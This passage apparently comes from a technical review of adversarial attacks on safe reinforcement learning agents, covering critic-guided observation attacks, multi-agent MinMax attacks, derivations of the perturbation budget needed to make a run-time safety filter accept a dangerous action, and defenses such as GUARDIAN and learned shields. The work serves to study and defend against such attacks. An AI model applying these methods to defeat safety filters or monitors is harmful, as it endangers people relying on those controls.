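Liu and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks, each with a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the agent earns reward for the distance it travels and incurs cost for crossing a side boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving quickly around a circle that lies partly outside the safe region, and incurs cost for leaving that region. They trained each agent with 5 random seeds and tested each trained policy over 50 episodes per attack. The budget was ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The table gives the average cost per episode.

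| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Adaptive action difference | Maximum Cost | Maximum Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
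| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

In Car-Run, the driving task used earlier to illustrate stealthiness, both critic-guided attacks raised the cost to about 184, compared with 3.7 under the adaptive action-difference attack. Episodes last 200 steps, so the car incurred cost at nearly every step. The cost varied by less than 1 between episodes, which suggests that it had reached a ceiling and that the tie is little evidence that the two attacks are equally strong. The task suits the Maximum Reward attack particularly well because driving faster both earns reward and breaks the speed limit.

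The 50-fold difference from 3.7 overstates the critic's importance, because random noise alone produced a cost of 16.7 in the same task. The critic-guided attacks did 11 times as much damage as noise. Liu and colleagues call the adaptive attack the stronger of the two action-difference attacks, but it caused more cost than the plain one in only three of the six tasks. The adaptive attack interferes in only a tenth of states, which may be why it caused less cost than noise in Car-Run, Drone-Run and Car-Circle.

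Liu and colleagues' Car-Circle videos show why changing the action as much as possible is a poor strategy against a constrained agent. Under the plain action-difference attack, the car drives badly but stays in the safe region. When the attacker interferes only near the boundary, the car crosses it.

The exception is Drone-Circle, where the plain action-difference attack caused a cost of 42.0 and the adaptive one 29.0, compared with 24.1 for the Maximum Cost attack and 20.0 for the Maximum Reward attack. The standard deviations were about 18 to 37, so the order of the four attacks is uncertain. Even so, an attacker who found the true maximum would have caused an average cost of at least 42. The Maximum Cost attack as implemented is therefore not the worst case, and an agent that withstands it may still be vulnerable to another attack within the same budget.

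The Maximum Reward attack also failed to increase the reward in this task. It lowered the drone's reward from 707, the value without an attack, to 122. In Car-Circle, it lowered the reward from 447 to 296. These losses are too large for the attack to be stealthy in either task. The temptation of higher reward can't explain the added cost either, because the attacked agents earned less. They may have lost control. The drone's low total cost could reflect early crashes, but Liu and colleagues report only totals, which can't confirm this.

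In the other four tasks, the Maximum Reward attack raised the reward by 2 to 24 percent, as intended. The Maximum Cost attack raised the reward in Car-Run and lowered it by less than 2 percent in the other three, a loss few operators would notice.

Liu and colleagues report that the Maximum Reward attack often caused more cost than the Maximum Cost attack, as in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. An attacker that had an accurate cost critic and planned over the whole episode would always cause at least as much cost by maximizing it directly, so the result is evidence that the cost critic guided the attack poorly. Liu and colleagues also mixed the two objectives in different proportions, found that no mixture was consistently best, and concluded that the outcome depends heavily on how well each critic has been learned. The cost critic may be weaker because a well-trained agent seldom violates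 its constraint, which leaves few examples of violations to learn from.

The ranking changes with the training algorithm. Besides PPO-Lagrangian, they attacked agents trained with three other constrained methods, FOCOPS, SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, on the two car tasks. With SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, the Maximum Cost attack did more damage in all ten comparisons. Both methods train action-value critics as part of training the agent, which may give the attacker a better cost critic.

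The size of the effect also varies with the training algorithm. In Car-Run, the Maximum Cost attack raised the average cost to 27 with FOCOPS, 23 with CVPO, and between 42 and 168 with SAC-Lagrangian, depending on how much randomness the training encouraged. The figure of 184 is therefore at the top of the range, but all of these agents went from almost no violations without an attack to costs far above 5 with one. Agents that Liu and colleagues trained under attack did much better.

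### Attacks on teams of agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the critic-guided attack to teams of agents. The agents share one reward, but each has its own cost and limit. The attacker knows the policies, the critics and the full state, but can falsify the observations of only m randomly chosen agents, each within the budget ε. The paper measures damage by the rise in the team's total cost.

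In a team, the cost of two agents' actions together can exceed the sum of the costs of each action alone. If two cars approach a junction, either one can enter early without much danger as long as the other waits, but they may collide if both enter early. An attacker who plans for each agent separately will miss this. Agents whose observations have not been altered can also compensate, for example by braking when another car does something dangerous, which Zhu and colleagues call "Cooperative Resistance".

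Their MinMax attack takes both into account. It first chooses target actions for the compromised agents by solving

max over a_M, min over v_U of Q_C(s, a_M, a_U + v_U)

where a_M stands for the actions of the compromised agents, a_U for the usual actions of the others, and v_U for the corrections the others might make. The joint critic Q_C scores the actions of the whole team in the true state s. The minimum makes the attacker prepare for the corrections that reduce the cost most, up to a size that the attacker sets with a parameter α. In a second stage the attacker looks for false observations, within the budget, that bring each compromised policy's action as close as possible to its target. The first stage ignores the budget, so a target may be out of reach.

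The treatment of resistance is approximate. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the team is exactly at its cost limit and the uncompromised agents can still affect the cost, those agents have some response that would cancel a small increase. They don't prove that trained policies make this response. The uncompromised agents also can't respond in the same time step, since they act on their own true observations and learn of the attack only through its consequences. The minimum is in effect a guess about their next move. In a simulated junction with six cars, including the minimum brought the predicted corrections closer to what the agents did next. In a test of α from 0 to 0.1, the attack caused the most cost with α between 0.04 and 0.06.

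MinMax-C uses the cost critic, and a second version, MinMax-R, uses the reward critic instead. In MinMax-R, the minimum is over responses that lose the most reward. These responses don't necessarily prevent a violation, so the idea of resistance fits this version less well.

For a single step under attack, the team's expected cost rises by at most

2m²εL_max c_ind (p_s + γ/(1 − γ))

where L_max is the largest Lipschitz constant of any agent's policy, p_s is now the highest probability of entering an unsafe state under any joint action, and c_ind limits how much one agent's action can change the team's cost. With m = 1 and c_ind = C_m this is the bound for a single agent. The square comes from multiplying two quantities that each grow in proportion to m. Falsifying m observations can shift the team's action probabilities by up to mL_max ε, and changing m agents' actions can change the critic's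 value by up to m times the effect of one.

With the numbers used earlier and c_ind = 1, the bound is 9.9 for one compromised agent, 39.6 for two and 89.2 for three, while doubling ε only doubles the bound. For an attack that lasts a whole episode, Zhu and colleagues add a term that grows with m³ε². They suggest that compromising more agents may do more harm than using larger perturbations, but this needs experimental evidence because an upper bound can grow much faster than the damage it limits.

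In their main test, six agents control two robot hands that turn two objects, and a cost arises whenever one particular finger moves too far. They attacked teams trained with four algorithms. Two of them, MACPO and MAPPO-Lag, are multi-agent versions of constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian. The other two are HASAC-Lag, whose critic estimates the expected cost, and WCMASAC, whose critic estimates the worst part of the cost distribution. The table shows the average cost per episode with three compromised agents and ε = 0.06.

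| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Maximum Cost | Maximum Reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 50.1 |

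A MinMax attack caused the highest cost against every algorithm, including when one or two agents were compromised. On MAPPO-Lag, MinMax-C raised the cost from 0 to 21.4 and the reward slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. Noise and the action-difference attack caused no violations. The older Maximum Cost attack raised the cost to 18.6, so most of the increase came from following the cost critic's gradient, and the MinMax objective added about 15 percent.

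Using the critic made little difference to how much damage the attacks did to MACPO and HASAC-Lag. Random noise raised MACPO's cost to 128.8, and MinMax-C raised it to 129.8. The critic did make the attack stealthier, since noise lowered MACPO's reward from 526 to 497, whereas MinMax-C raised it to 538.

Zhu and colleagues compared each MinMax attack with its older counterpart in 24 pairings. MinMax produced a higher average cost every time, but in seven pairings the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference includes zero. One of the larger gains is also doubtful. With two compromised agents, MinMax-R reached a cost of 21.5 on WCMASAC in the main results, but only 15.1 in a later test with what appear to be the same settings. The Maximum Reward attack reached 14.3. The improvement over the older attacks is probably real but fairly small.

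With one, two and three compromised agents, MinMax-C added 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 to the cost on WCMASAC, which is roughly proportional to the number of agents. On MACPO it added 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7, so the third agent added very little. In neither case did the damage grow with the square of the number of compromised agents. The cost also rose with each compromised agent in a second task, where six agents control a robot running past moving obstacles. The number of agents had a more visible effect than the size of the perturbation, as Zhu and colleagues had suggested. As with single agents, the more useful critic depends on the task. MinMax-R did the most damage against all four algorithms in the running task, whereas MinMax-C usually did the most in the hand task.

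Larger perturbations sometimes caused less cost. On WCMASAC in the hand task, the attack was strongest at about ε = 0.06 and weakened beyond it when two or three agents were compromised. A larger budget cannot weaken an optimal attack, because every smaller perturbation remains available. The decline must therefore come from the search or from errors in the critic, so these measurements, like those for Drone-Circle, understate the cost an attack can cause.

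Computation time is a practical obstacle for these attacks. The MinMax attacks needed about 0.6 seconds per time step, which is too slow to attack a team that acts twice a second. The Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks took about 0.4 seconds with two compromised agents and 0.7 seconds with four.

Zhu and colleagues also claim more broadly that the safety rules a team learns make its members more predictable and so easier to attack. Their experiments can't settle this because all four algorithms train constrained teams. A test would also need to attack unconstrained teams on the same tasks.

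## Attacks on critics that approve or block actions at run time

Critic-guided attacks use a critic to deceive a policy. If the agent has a safety filter, an attacker can also deceive the filter's critic. The filter approves or blocks an action by comparing the critic's estimate with a threshold, so a small error can reverse the decision when the estimate is near the threshold.

### How large a perturbation changes the decision

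Suppose the critic estimates the probability of failure and the filter blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold τ. The policy proposes a dangerous action a in state s, and the critic correctly rates it above τ. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation, changing each of its n coordinates by at most ε. If the critic is roughly linear near s, the new estimate is

Q(s + δ, a) ≈ Q(s, a) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

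where the gradient component gᵢ is the rate at which the estimate rises with coordinate i. Each coordinate can lower the estimate by at most ε|gᵢ|. Together they can lower it by at most ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. The filter accepts the action once this reduction covers the gap between the estimate and the threshold:

ε ≥ (Q(s, a) − τ) / ‖g‖₁

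With an estimated risk of 0.35, a threshold of 0.2 and a gradient norm of 4, the attacker needs ε = 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. The same calculation applies to false alarms, where the estimated risk starts below the threshold. A harmless action with an estimated risk of 0.05 is also 0.15 from the threshold, so blocking it takes an ε just over 0.0375 if the gradient norm is the same.

A critic can have a gradient norm of 4 even if it reacts only weakly to each reading, for example with 100 readings that each have a slope of 0.04. Changing one reading by 0.0375 moves the estimate by only 0.0015, but changing every reading by that amount, each in its worst direction, moves it by 0.15. If each reading instead shifted up or down by 0.0375 at random, the errors would mostly cancel out and the estimate would typically change by about 0.015, a tenth of what the attacker needs. A filter can therefore do well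 in tests with sensor noise and still fail under an attack that changes each reading by no more than the noise does.

Earlier guarantees for run-time monitors assume that the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. Random errors cause failures at a rate that a designer can estimate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control of mobile networks, argues that deliberate corruption changes the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity". In the paper's linear example, an attacker needs a budget above 0.0375 to change the decision, and can then change it every time the same situation occurs.

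Calibrating the threshold on data doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the critic's scores for dangerous actions kept out of training. With 99 such actions and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest danger score. The filter then accepts a new dangerous action with probability at most 5 percent if its score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, which roughly means that it comes from the same distribution. An attacker who lowers the new score breaks this condition.

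A stricter threshold, like a critic trained to overestimate danger, makes it easier for an attacker to block harmless actions. When τ is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1, the budget needed to hide the dangerous action rises from 0.0375 to 0.0625, but the budget needed to block the harmless action falls to 0.0125.

The formula assumes that the proposed action stays the same, but the policy may propose a different action if it reads the same false observation. The formula also assumes that the attacker can change every reading. If the attacker can reach only some sensors, the sum includes only the gradient components for those sensors. An attacker may also be able to alter the critic's record of the proposed action, in which case the sum must include the critic's gradient with respect to the action. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022)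 perturbs both the sensor readings and the control commands that learned safety monitors receive.

### Critics with saturated values and sudden jumps

The linear approximation can be badly wrong for latent safety filters, whose margin function is often a classifier trained on hand-labeled images. The training loss pushes the classifier's output above a fixed positive value for safe images and below a negative one for failures, but the labels don't show how close a safe image is to failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows that the resulting margin is nearly flat on either side of the failure boundary and changes abruptly there. The values of a critic computed from this margin saturate in the same way, so many actions look equally safe until just before failure.

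The paper also proves a limit on how steep the critic can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

L_V and L_ℓ are the Lipschitz constants of the value function and the margin, the fastest rates at which they change with the state. L_f is the largest factor by which one step under the same action can multiply the distance between two nearby states. The bound guarantees that a smooth margin gives a smooth value function only if γL_f is below 1. At the paper's training setting of γ = 0.995, this means the distance between nearby states can grow by no more than about 0.5 percent per step. The paper acknowledges that latent spaces may not meet its assumptions and that physical contact can make the bound weak.

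For the flip condition, the gradient of a saturated critic at one point is a poor guide to the budget an attacker needs. Suppose a filter accepts actions with a reachability value above 0.1, and a dangerous action has a value of −0.9. On the flat part of the critic, the gradient norm might be 0.01, so the formula gives ε = 1.0 / 0.01 = 100. But if the value jumps to 0.9 at an observation only 0.02 away, a budget of 0.02 is enough, and the formula overestimates the required budget by a factor of 5,000.

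Flat regions also give a gradient-based attack little information about where to search, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the filter is robust. To rule out a flipped decision, a designer needs a bound on the critic's output over all observations within the perturbation budget, which formal verification provides.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* smooths the margin by adding a training penalty that keeps the margin's slope between safe and failed examples close to a small target. The largest change in the margin between consecutive steps, averaged over 100 runs of a simulated car, fell from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of classification accuracy. The smoother critic lets the filter adjust an action slightly instead of switching to the fallback policy. When a real robot arm lifted an open bag of candy, 80 percent of trials succeeded with this filter, compared with 38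 percent with a switching filter.

These tests used unaltered images, so they don't show that smoothing makes an attack harder. The encoder comes before the margin and may still turn a small change in the image into a large change in the latent state. Smaller slopes also help only if the distance to the threshold doesn't shrink with them. Dividing the critic's outputs and the threshold by ten makes the gradient norm ten times smaller, but an attacker needs the same size of change to the input to cross the threshold.

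Smoothing the critic also can't restore information the encoder has lost. If the encoder maps a false image of a dangerous state to the same latent state as an image of a safe one, the filter will approve or block the same actions in both cases.

### World-model errors without an attacker

Latent filters also accept dangerous actions when nobody has tampered with the sensors. If the world model that generates a critic's training sequences predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the critic learns to rate that action as safe.

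*When World Models Lie* simulates a car entering a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The world model had learned from 1,500 trajectories without the zone, so it underestimated how far the car would travel. The existing latent filters tested for comparison intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

Two of these filters had warning signals, but neither signal promptly detected the slippery zone. UNISafe treats disagreement among several prediction networks as a sign of danger, but the networks made similar wrong predictions, and their disagreement was no greater inside the zone than outside it. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the critic's estimate exceeds its training target. That target depends on the same faulty critic, and the signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

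The paper's own filter compares each latent state that the world model predicted with the one encoded from the actual observation. It uses recent differences to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, then acts on the lowest safety value it finds in that ball. If the predicted state has a value of 0.3 but the filter finds a state in the ball with a value of 0.05, a threshold of 0.15 makes it switch to the safety policy. The filter searches by gradient, so it may miss the true minimum.

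In 480 hardware runs, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When the world model received observations ten steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for a robot acting 15 times a second.

Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not guarantee that the robot is safe. With the settings from the tomato experiment, there is a probability of at least 75 percent that the error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps. For a 100-step run, that limit is 62 percent of steps. The theorem also assumes that the calibration runs are exchangeable with the deployed ones, which may be false once the filter starts intervening.

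In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) deal with overconfidence when they train the filter. The same action can have different outcomes because of things the robot can't observe, such as how much oil is on a spatula, so Seo and Bajcsy train the critic on the worst outcome in a set of plausible next latent states. They exclude implausible states because an arbitrary change in latent space may represent something physically impossible, and guarding against it would make the filter too cautious. In tests with a real robot arm, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

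A safety filter that relies on a poor world model can cause more violations than having no filter. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared critics that score the proposed action directly with critics that score the next state predicted by a world model. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to place an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Without a filter, it averaged 4.98 violations per episode. With a vision network called R3M, direct scoring reduced this to 1.88, but scoring predicted states raised it to 8.14. With another vision network, DINO, the average was 3.52 for direct scoring and 1.86 for scoring predicted states. The world model built on DINO predicted future images more accurately than the one built on R3M. They also found that a network that classified failures well didn't necessarily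 make a good filter.

These failures can happen without an attacker, but they can make an attack easier. If a world-model error lowers the estimated risk in the earlier example from 0.35 to 0.25, the budget needed to hide the danger falls from 0.0375 to 0.0125. The comparison in *When World Models Lie* can't reliably detect attacks, because an attacker who controls the image also affects the encoded state. A small difference shows only that the image agrees with the prediction, and the image may still be false. The paper tests delayed observations but not deliberately falsified ones.

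### GUARDIAN's defense against false observations

Rober and colleagues show that falsified sensor data can make an ordinary filter accept unsafe actions. Their own filter, GUARDIAN, considers every state the system could be in, given the attacker's budget. At each step:

1. The filter receives an observation that an attacker may have changed by up to ε in each coordinate. The true observation must therefore lie within ε of it.
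2. A verification tool called CROWN computes lower and upper limits on the state estimate that the neural network could produce from any observation in this range.
3. The filter widens these limits by the network's own maximum error, which the designer determines after training. The resulting set X contains the true state.
4. For the proposed action u, the filter computes Φ(X, u), the lowest reachability value that the next state could have. This minimum covers every state in X and every allowed disturbance, such as wind.
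5. If Φ(X, u) is zero or higher, the system executes u. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest Φ.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing on a runway whose edges are 10 m from the center line. The network estimates that it is 8.0 m to the left, but the verified range is 7.2 to 8.9 m, and the network's own error can be up to 0.3 m in either direction. The filter must consider every position from 6.9 to 9.2 m, so it overrides a steering command that would be safe at 8.0 m but not at 9.2 m.

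Rober and colleagues prove that a system stays safe if it starts in a safe state, meaning one from which it can still avoid failure, and two assumptions hold. The first is that the value function is smooth near the boundary of the safe states, and that in any convex region there, the same direction of control makes every state safer. The second is that X is small enough for all its states near the boundary to lie in one such region. The second assumption fails if the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, because it would need to turn right at one edge and left at the other.

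When the filter intervenes near the boundary, it may find no action that is safe for every state in X. The proof still holds because the true state has at least one safe action, and steering as far as possible in the shared direction is at least as safe as that action. A designer can check the first assumption in advance, but the filter must check the second while the system runs, because the size of X depends on the observation. The theorem does not guarantee safety at any step where that check fails.

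Rober and colleagues tested the GUARDIAN filter on a simulated taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images. An attack with ε = 0.021 made the aircraft leave the runway without the filter, but not with it. At one point the computed range of possible positions extended beyond the runway edge, and the filter applied the sharpest possible right turn. The researchers also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the computed ranges, and all stayed safe. Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds available.

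In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack had more effect when most landmarks lay along a diagonal, because they gave less information about movement across that diagonal. GUARDIAN computed wider ranges in the vulnerable areas and kept the vehicle farther from the boundary there. It kept all 20 sample trajectories safe in each landmark layout, while an ordinary reachability filter did not. Each step took only 0.0042 seconds because the estimator network was smaller.

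The third test compared GUARDIAN with filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach danger. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) had accounted for measurement error by tightening such a filter's safety condition. On a one-dimensional system with ε = 0.1, that method was safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN. With ε = 0.2, the error was too large for any valid function of this kind to exist. Two newer variants could then guarantee only that the system stayed within an enlarged region, part of which was unsafe, while GUARDIAN remained safe. The comparison favors GUARDIAN somewhat, because the other methods were not designed for deliberate attacks.

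GUARDIAN protects against errors in a learned state estimate, but its value function is not a learned critic. In the experiments, GUARDIAN computes that function on a grid from known equations of motion, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, three variables need 125,000 grid points, and twelve need about 2.4 × 10²⁰. The proof also covers only a single control input. The landmark vehicle had two, but Rober and colleagues could split it into two separate systems.

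The verification step scales better, since its computation is polynomial in the number of layers and neurons. Even so, the taxiing images had only 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers if each pixel has one value, while the color images for the simulated car in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* had 49,152. Rober and colleagues leave learned and latent value functions to future work, so GUARDIAN does not yet protect the image-based critics described earlier.

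Assuming the worst case also has a drawback when there is no attack. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies drones that must keep their distance from one another when satellite navigation is unreliable. Its filter gives the policy a worst-case view of the surrounding traffic, so the drones slow down earlier and more often, sometimes unnecessarily, which can lengthen flights. According to the paper, existing learned barrier functions assume accurate state information.

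### Learned detectors and shields

In an earlier study, *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to a system's state that would make its policy fail. They used the results to train a detector to recognize the states that such attacks produce, and then trained an auxiliary policy to return the system to states that the detector classified as safe. The detector and auxiliary policy together form a safety filter, which the paper calls a shield.

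They tested 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft in two ways. First, they repeated the attack on the original policy with the shield in place to see how many failures the shield prevented. Then they ran a new search against the shielded policy. The table shows five of the controllers, with the training algorithm in parentheses.

| Controller | Attacks on the original policy that the shield stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by attacking the shielded policy |
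|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (PPO) | 91.9% | 22.93% |
| Hopper (PPO) | 97.8% | 27.97% |
| Ant (SAC) | 96.0% | 94.02% |
| F-16 (PPO) | 96.4% | 96.69% |
| Helicopter (DDPG) | 100% | 100% |

The new search still found unsafe states for 17 of the 20 controllers, though it found at least 22.93 percent fewer such states than without the shield. The shields for the one-legged hopper and the F-16 stopped similar shares of the original attacks, but the hopper's shield gave far less protection against the new search. A shield's success against the attacks used to train it is therefore a poor predictor of its success against an attacker who adapts.

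Xiong and colleagues give no guarantee. Some states are unrecoverable under any policy, and they trained the detector only on attacks they had already found. Their attack changes the true state of the system, as a bump in the ground might, and not only the sensor reading, so the experiments don't show whether false observations could deceive the detector.

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) uses a critic to detect dangerous actions. Its method, AdvEx-RL, first trains an adversary policy to incur as much cost as possible, along with a critic that estimates the cost the adversary will incur. It then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible while avoiding states where the critic's estimate is high. At run time, the safety policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the proposed action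 exceeds a threshold.

This critic's estimate assumes the worst possible future behavior, so it may be high even when the agent could easily avoid harm. The threshold must allow for this, and Rahman and colleagues choose it separately for each environment.

The experiments compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods, including that of Srinivasan and colleagues, under random or adversarial changes to the agent's actions. Some tests also changed the environment's dynamics. AdvEx-RL kept its safety score above 75 percent and did better than the other methods. The score measures how much of the maximum episode length passes before a violation, not the share of episodes without one, so an agent that crashes at step 80 of 100 scores 80 percent. The attacks did not change the critic's observations, so the results are not evidence that the critic resists false ones.

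Switching between two policies could trap an agent in a loop in which the task policy approaches a danger and the safety policy backs away. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes with altered actions and found none. They did not test an attacker who raises the critic's estimate at every step. Such an attacker could keep the safety policy in control and prevent the agent from finishing its task.

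## Critic errors that arise without an attacker

A critic can rate dangerous actions as safe even when every sensor reading is correct, because any network trained on limited data makes errors. Policy training favors actions with a low estimated cost, whether they are safe or the critic has underestimated their cost. Without this preference, errors that were too low as often as too high might do little harm.

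### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of ten standard normal errors is −1.54 on average, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − 1.54 × 2 = 6.9. With a cost limit of 8, the agent would usually find an action whose estimate is within the limit, even though every action's true cost exceeds it. The bias in the lowest estimate grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.51 for a hundred.

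Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that underestimation bias is a key cause of constraint violations during training. The bias builds up through the Bellman equation. If selection lowers the next state's estimate by 0.1 at every update and γ = 0.99, the total error e settles at 9.9, the solution of e = 0.99(e + 0.1).

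Most constrained agents update their policy in small steps along the critic's gradient rather than picking from a list of actions, but a similar argument applies. Each step produces a policy with a lower estimated cost than the policy that the same step would have produced using the true costs, because the step minimized the estimate. But its true cost is at least as high. So if the critic doesn't overestimate, on average, the cost of the policy that the true costs would have produced, it underestimates the cost of the actual one.

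Lagrangian training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, note that this favors overestimated rewards and underestimated costs. The multiplier λ determines how strongly the cost estimate affects the choice of action. If ten actions are equally good and the errors of both critics have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen action's cost estimate is too low by 1.54 λ/√(1 + λ²) on average. This bias is zero for λ = 0, 1.09 for λ = 1 and 1.49 for λ = 4. It is therefore strongest when λ is high, which usually means that the agent has been exceeding its cost limit.

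Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two constrained algorithms: Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier more smoothly than the basic method. They compared the critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy and found consistent, substantial underestimation in several environments. Selection may not be the only cause, because costs are never negative and a new network's outputs usually start near zero, so a critic that is still learning will also underestimate high costs.

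### Why a cost limit is sensitive to errors that a ranking can absorb

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order. If the critic underestimates every reward by 3, the best action still looks best. But suppose three actions have true costs of 9, 12 and 14, and the limit is 10. A cost critic that underestimates every cost by 3 puts them at 6, 9 and 11, so the second action wrongly appears to be allowed.

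A uniform error in the cost critic does this damage only where an algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed number, as a safety filter does. The error cancels out of the cost advantage, Q_C − V_C, if both terms contain it. PPO-Lagrangian also updates its multiplier from recorded costs, so a uniform error may have little effect there. Errors due to selection are more harmful because they are largest for the actions the policy prefers, so they also change the ranking of actions.

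An agent that collects its own data can correct such an error by taking the action whose cost was underestimated and recording the actual cost, but doing so may violate the constraint. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot correct the error this way.

### Critics that overestimate on purpose

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues from 2020 was an early remedy. Its training minimizes

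½ (Bellman error)² + α ( E_data[Q_C(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s, a)] )

where the first average is over recorded actions and the second over actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The added term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the policy's choices, by an amount that depends on α. If the policy chooses the same actions as those in the data, the two averages cancel. If it prefers an action with little data behind it, the estimate for that action rises.

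In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Even with the allowed failure probability set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's early errors. The failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies a similar idea to offline learning by training the critic to keep its average estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a set value.

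### Using disagreement between critics

Another remedy is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues train four cost critics and use an upper confidence bound equal to the mean of the critics' estimates plus twice the standard deviation. If the critics estimate an action's cost at 6, 7, 9 and 10, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the bound is 11.2. This exceeds a limit of 10, although the mean is below it. During training, the algorithm averages the bound over states and actions and compares the result with the limit to decide whether the next update should increase reward, reduce cost or do some of both.

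On four simulated running tasks, the trained policies had average costs between 0 and 89 percent of the limit. Each of the six other offline methods in the comparison exceeded the limit on at least one task. But Guo and colleagues also keep the policy close to the behavior in the dataset and use a rule for conflicts between reward and cost. They don't test the method without the ensemble, so the ensemble's contribution is unknown.

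*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks actions at run time using the highest of four cost critics' estimates. The paper calls this a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely. If the critics' errors were independent and normal, choosing the action with the lowest such estimate in the ten-action example would give an average error of almost exactly zero. With a hundred actions, the chosen estimate would be about 0.58 standard deviations too low on average, compared with 2.51 for a single critic.

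In practice, critics' errors are correlated because the critics usually learn from the same data. If all four made the same error, taking the highest estimate wouldn't reduce it. Gao and colleagues tested using the higher of two cost critics' estimates on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They attribute this to the remaining correlation between the networks. Li and colleagues instead have each critic predict a range of possible costs, pool the predictions and discard the lowest ones.

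### Raising estimates near remembered violations

Gao and colleagues' own method, MICE, raises the estimate only near states that have already proved unsafe. It stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost, and adds an "intrinsic cost" to any state that resembles them. For each of the ten nearest stored states, at distance l, the similarity is 0.001/(l² + 0.001). This equals 1 for an identical state and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum of these similarities, which the algorithm then normalizes. The critic's training target becomes

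c + β c_I + γ E[ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

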